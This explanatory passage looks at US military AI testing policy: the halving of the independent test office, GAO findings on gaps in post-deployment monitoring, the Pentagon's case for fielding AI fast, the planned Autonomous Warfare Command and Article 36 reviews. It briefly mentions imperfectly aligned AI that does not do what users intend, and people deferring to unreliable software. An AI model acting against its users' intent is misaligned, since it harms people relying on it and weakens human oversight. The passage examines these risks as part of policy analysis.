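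Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 as an independent check on the armed services' testing of their own weapons. Under the directive, the office oversees standards for testing autonomous weapons. For programmes on its oversight list, it also approves test plans and judges whether the tests were realistic enough.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and stop using contractors for support. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cuts would save more than \$300 million a year. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, warned that the smaller office might not be able to oversee important programmes properly.

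The services still test their own weapons after the cuts, but with half the people, the office has to cover fewer programmes or examine each one less closely. Outsiders can't easily measure the effect, because the public rarely learns of a flaw that an extra reviewer would have found. Testing AI against an adaptive enemy also takes specialists who can train or direct that enemy, and a small office may not have many of them.

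The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found other weaknesses in October 2026. It surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The division that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten posts. The survey was small, and some projects were at an early stage, but the uncertainty about monitoring matters because monitoring is the main way to find out whether a simulated result holds in real use.

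### The case for speed

Hegseth argued in the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 that moving too slowly is riskier than fielding imperfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that does not always do what its users intend. The strategy lists testing and certification among the possible barriers to fast fielding and allows officials to waive requirements that don't come from law. It also funds AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes, so it is directly relevant to learned commanders.

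Officials justify the hurry mainly by pointing to adversaries. In the June memorandum, the White House blames earlier administrations' bureaucracy for slowing adoption while competitors fielded their own AI. The targeting doctrine approved in April goes further, stating in a passage quoted by NDTV that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". CSIS adds that Russia is learning from every engagement in Ukraine and that the United States can't match this by deliberating.

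For some equipment, the harm from delay can outweigh the risk of an incomplete test. In a September memo on counter-drone weapons, Hegseth asked commanders to weigh the two together, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. He also limited legal reviews to 10 days once reviewers have the information they need, allowed temporary approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk, and told units to reuse one another's test results. This approach makes sense for a jammer that two bases need against the same type of drone, but it would suit a learned commander poorly because a result from one battle may not apply to the next.

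Critics object that officials are removing checks before building replacements. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accuses the administration of paying lip service to constitutional rights in the memorandum. Its complaint concerns civil liberties more than battlefield performance, but the GAO's findings suggest a similar problem with testing. In a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the Pentagon said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That assurance does little to replace testing if people defer to software that has become less reliable, as they did in the experiments on automation bias.

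The planned Autonomous Warfare Command shows how the Pentagon wants to judge new systems. Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 as a four-star headquarters for the military's drones and robots. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November calls for the Pentagon to nominate a commander by 7 January and for the command to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. If Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation, Hegseth is expected to delegate the powers he already has, according to the memo. Support in Congress looked tenuous in December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

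In a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the project's leaders wrote that the Pentagon will use "competitions, exercises and combat performance" to decide which systems to buy in quantity. Competitions and exercises could supply the field evidence that learned commanders lack, if the organisers publish scores and let the opposing side adapt. Combat results are harder to interpret, and by the time they are available, any failures will have killed people.

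A bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee would create a similar command and give it authority over its own operational tests, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The organisation responsible for fielding drones quickly would also help decide whether they work. This makes the independent test office, which has just lost half its staff, more important.

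### Legal review of new weapons

Other countries, including the United Kingdom, have ratified Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the laws of war. Article 36 of the treaty requires them to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but Directive 3000.09 also requires legal reviews.

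Article 36's phrase "means or method of warfare" is broader than "weapon system". Some lawyers argue that it covers software that changes how a force chooses its targets, even if a person approves each one. On that reading, Article 36 would apply to some of the decision support that the US directive leaves out.

A legal review requires much of the same evidence as a robustness test, although it doesn't establish that a system is effective. A lawyer can't judge whether software distinguishes schools from barracks without knowing its error rate in the conditions where the army will use it. States carry out these reviews themselves and seldom publish them, so outsiders can't tell how much evidence the reviewers demand.

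Nearly 100 countries pushed for quick adoption of binding international rules on autonomous weapons at talks in Geneva in November 2026, but the talks required unanimous agreement, and the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed. The talks ended with a decision to spend two more years on proposals, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026).

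### What would count as proof

If the Army wanted the OpSim commander to control armed drones, the system's record in simulation would fall well short of what the directive requires, despite the low casualty figures. That record comes from one familiar battle against an enemy that never adapted, and no soldiers had to understand the system's orders or notice when it went wrong.

A convincing case would need field trials with ordinary soldiers against an opposing force that had practised fighting the system. The testers would have to record both losses and attacks on the wrong targets, because the directive defines unintended engagements to include unacceptable civilian harm.

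Testers could still use simulation to decide which situations deserve an expensive field trial. The directive also calls for simulation "whenever feasible" to check that later software changes haven't damaged critical safety features. This suits a learned commander, which engineers might retrain every week, although it is a narrower check than repeating the whole test. For the original test of a major weapon programme, US law does not count an assessment based only on computer modelling or simulation as operational testing.

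A simulation result alone therefore could not satisfy the rules for a major weapon. It might be enough for software that only recommends plans, because the June memorandum requires testing but lets officials decide what kind. Results from OpSim could be enough to let the learned commander draft a brigade's attack, as long as an officer approved the plan, even if the same results would not justify letting it control armed drones.
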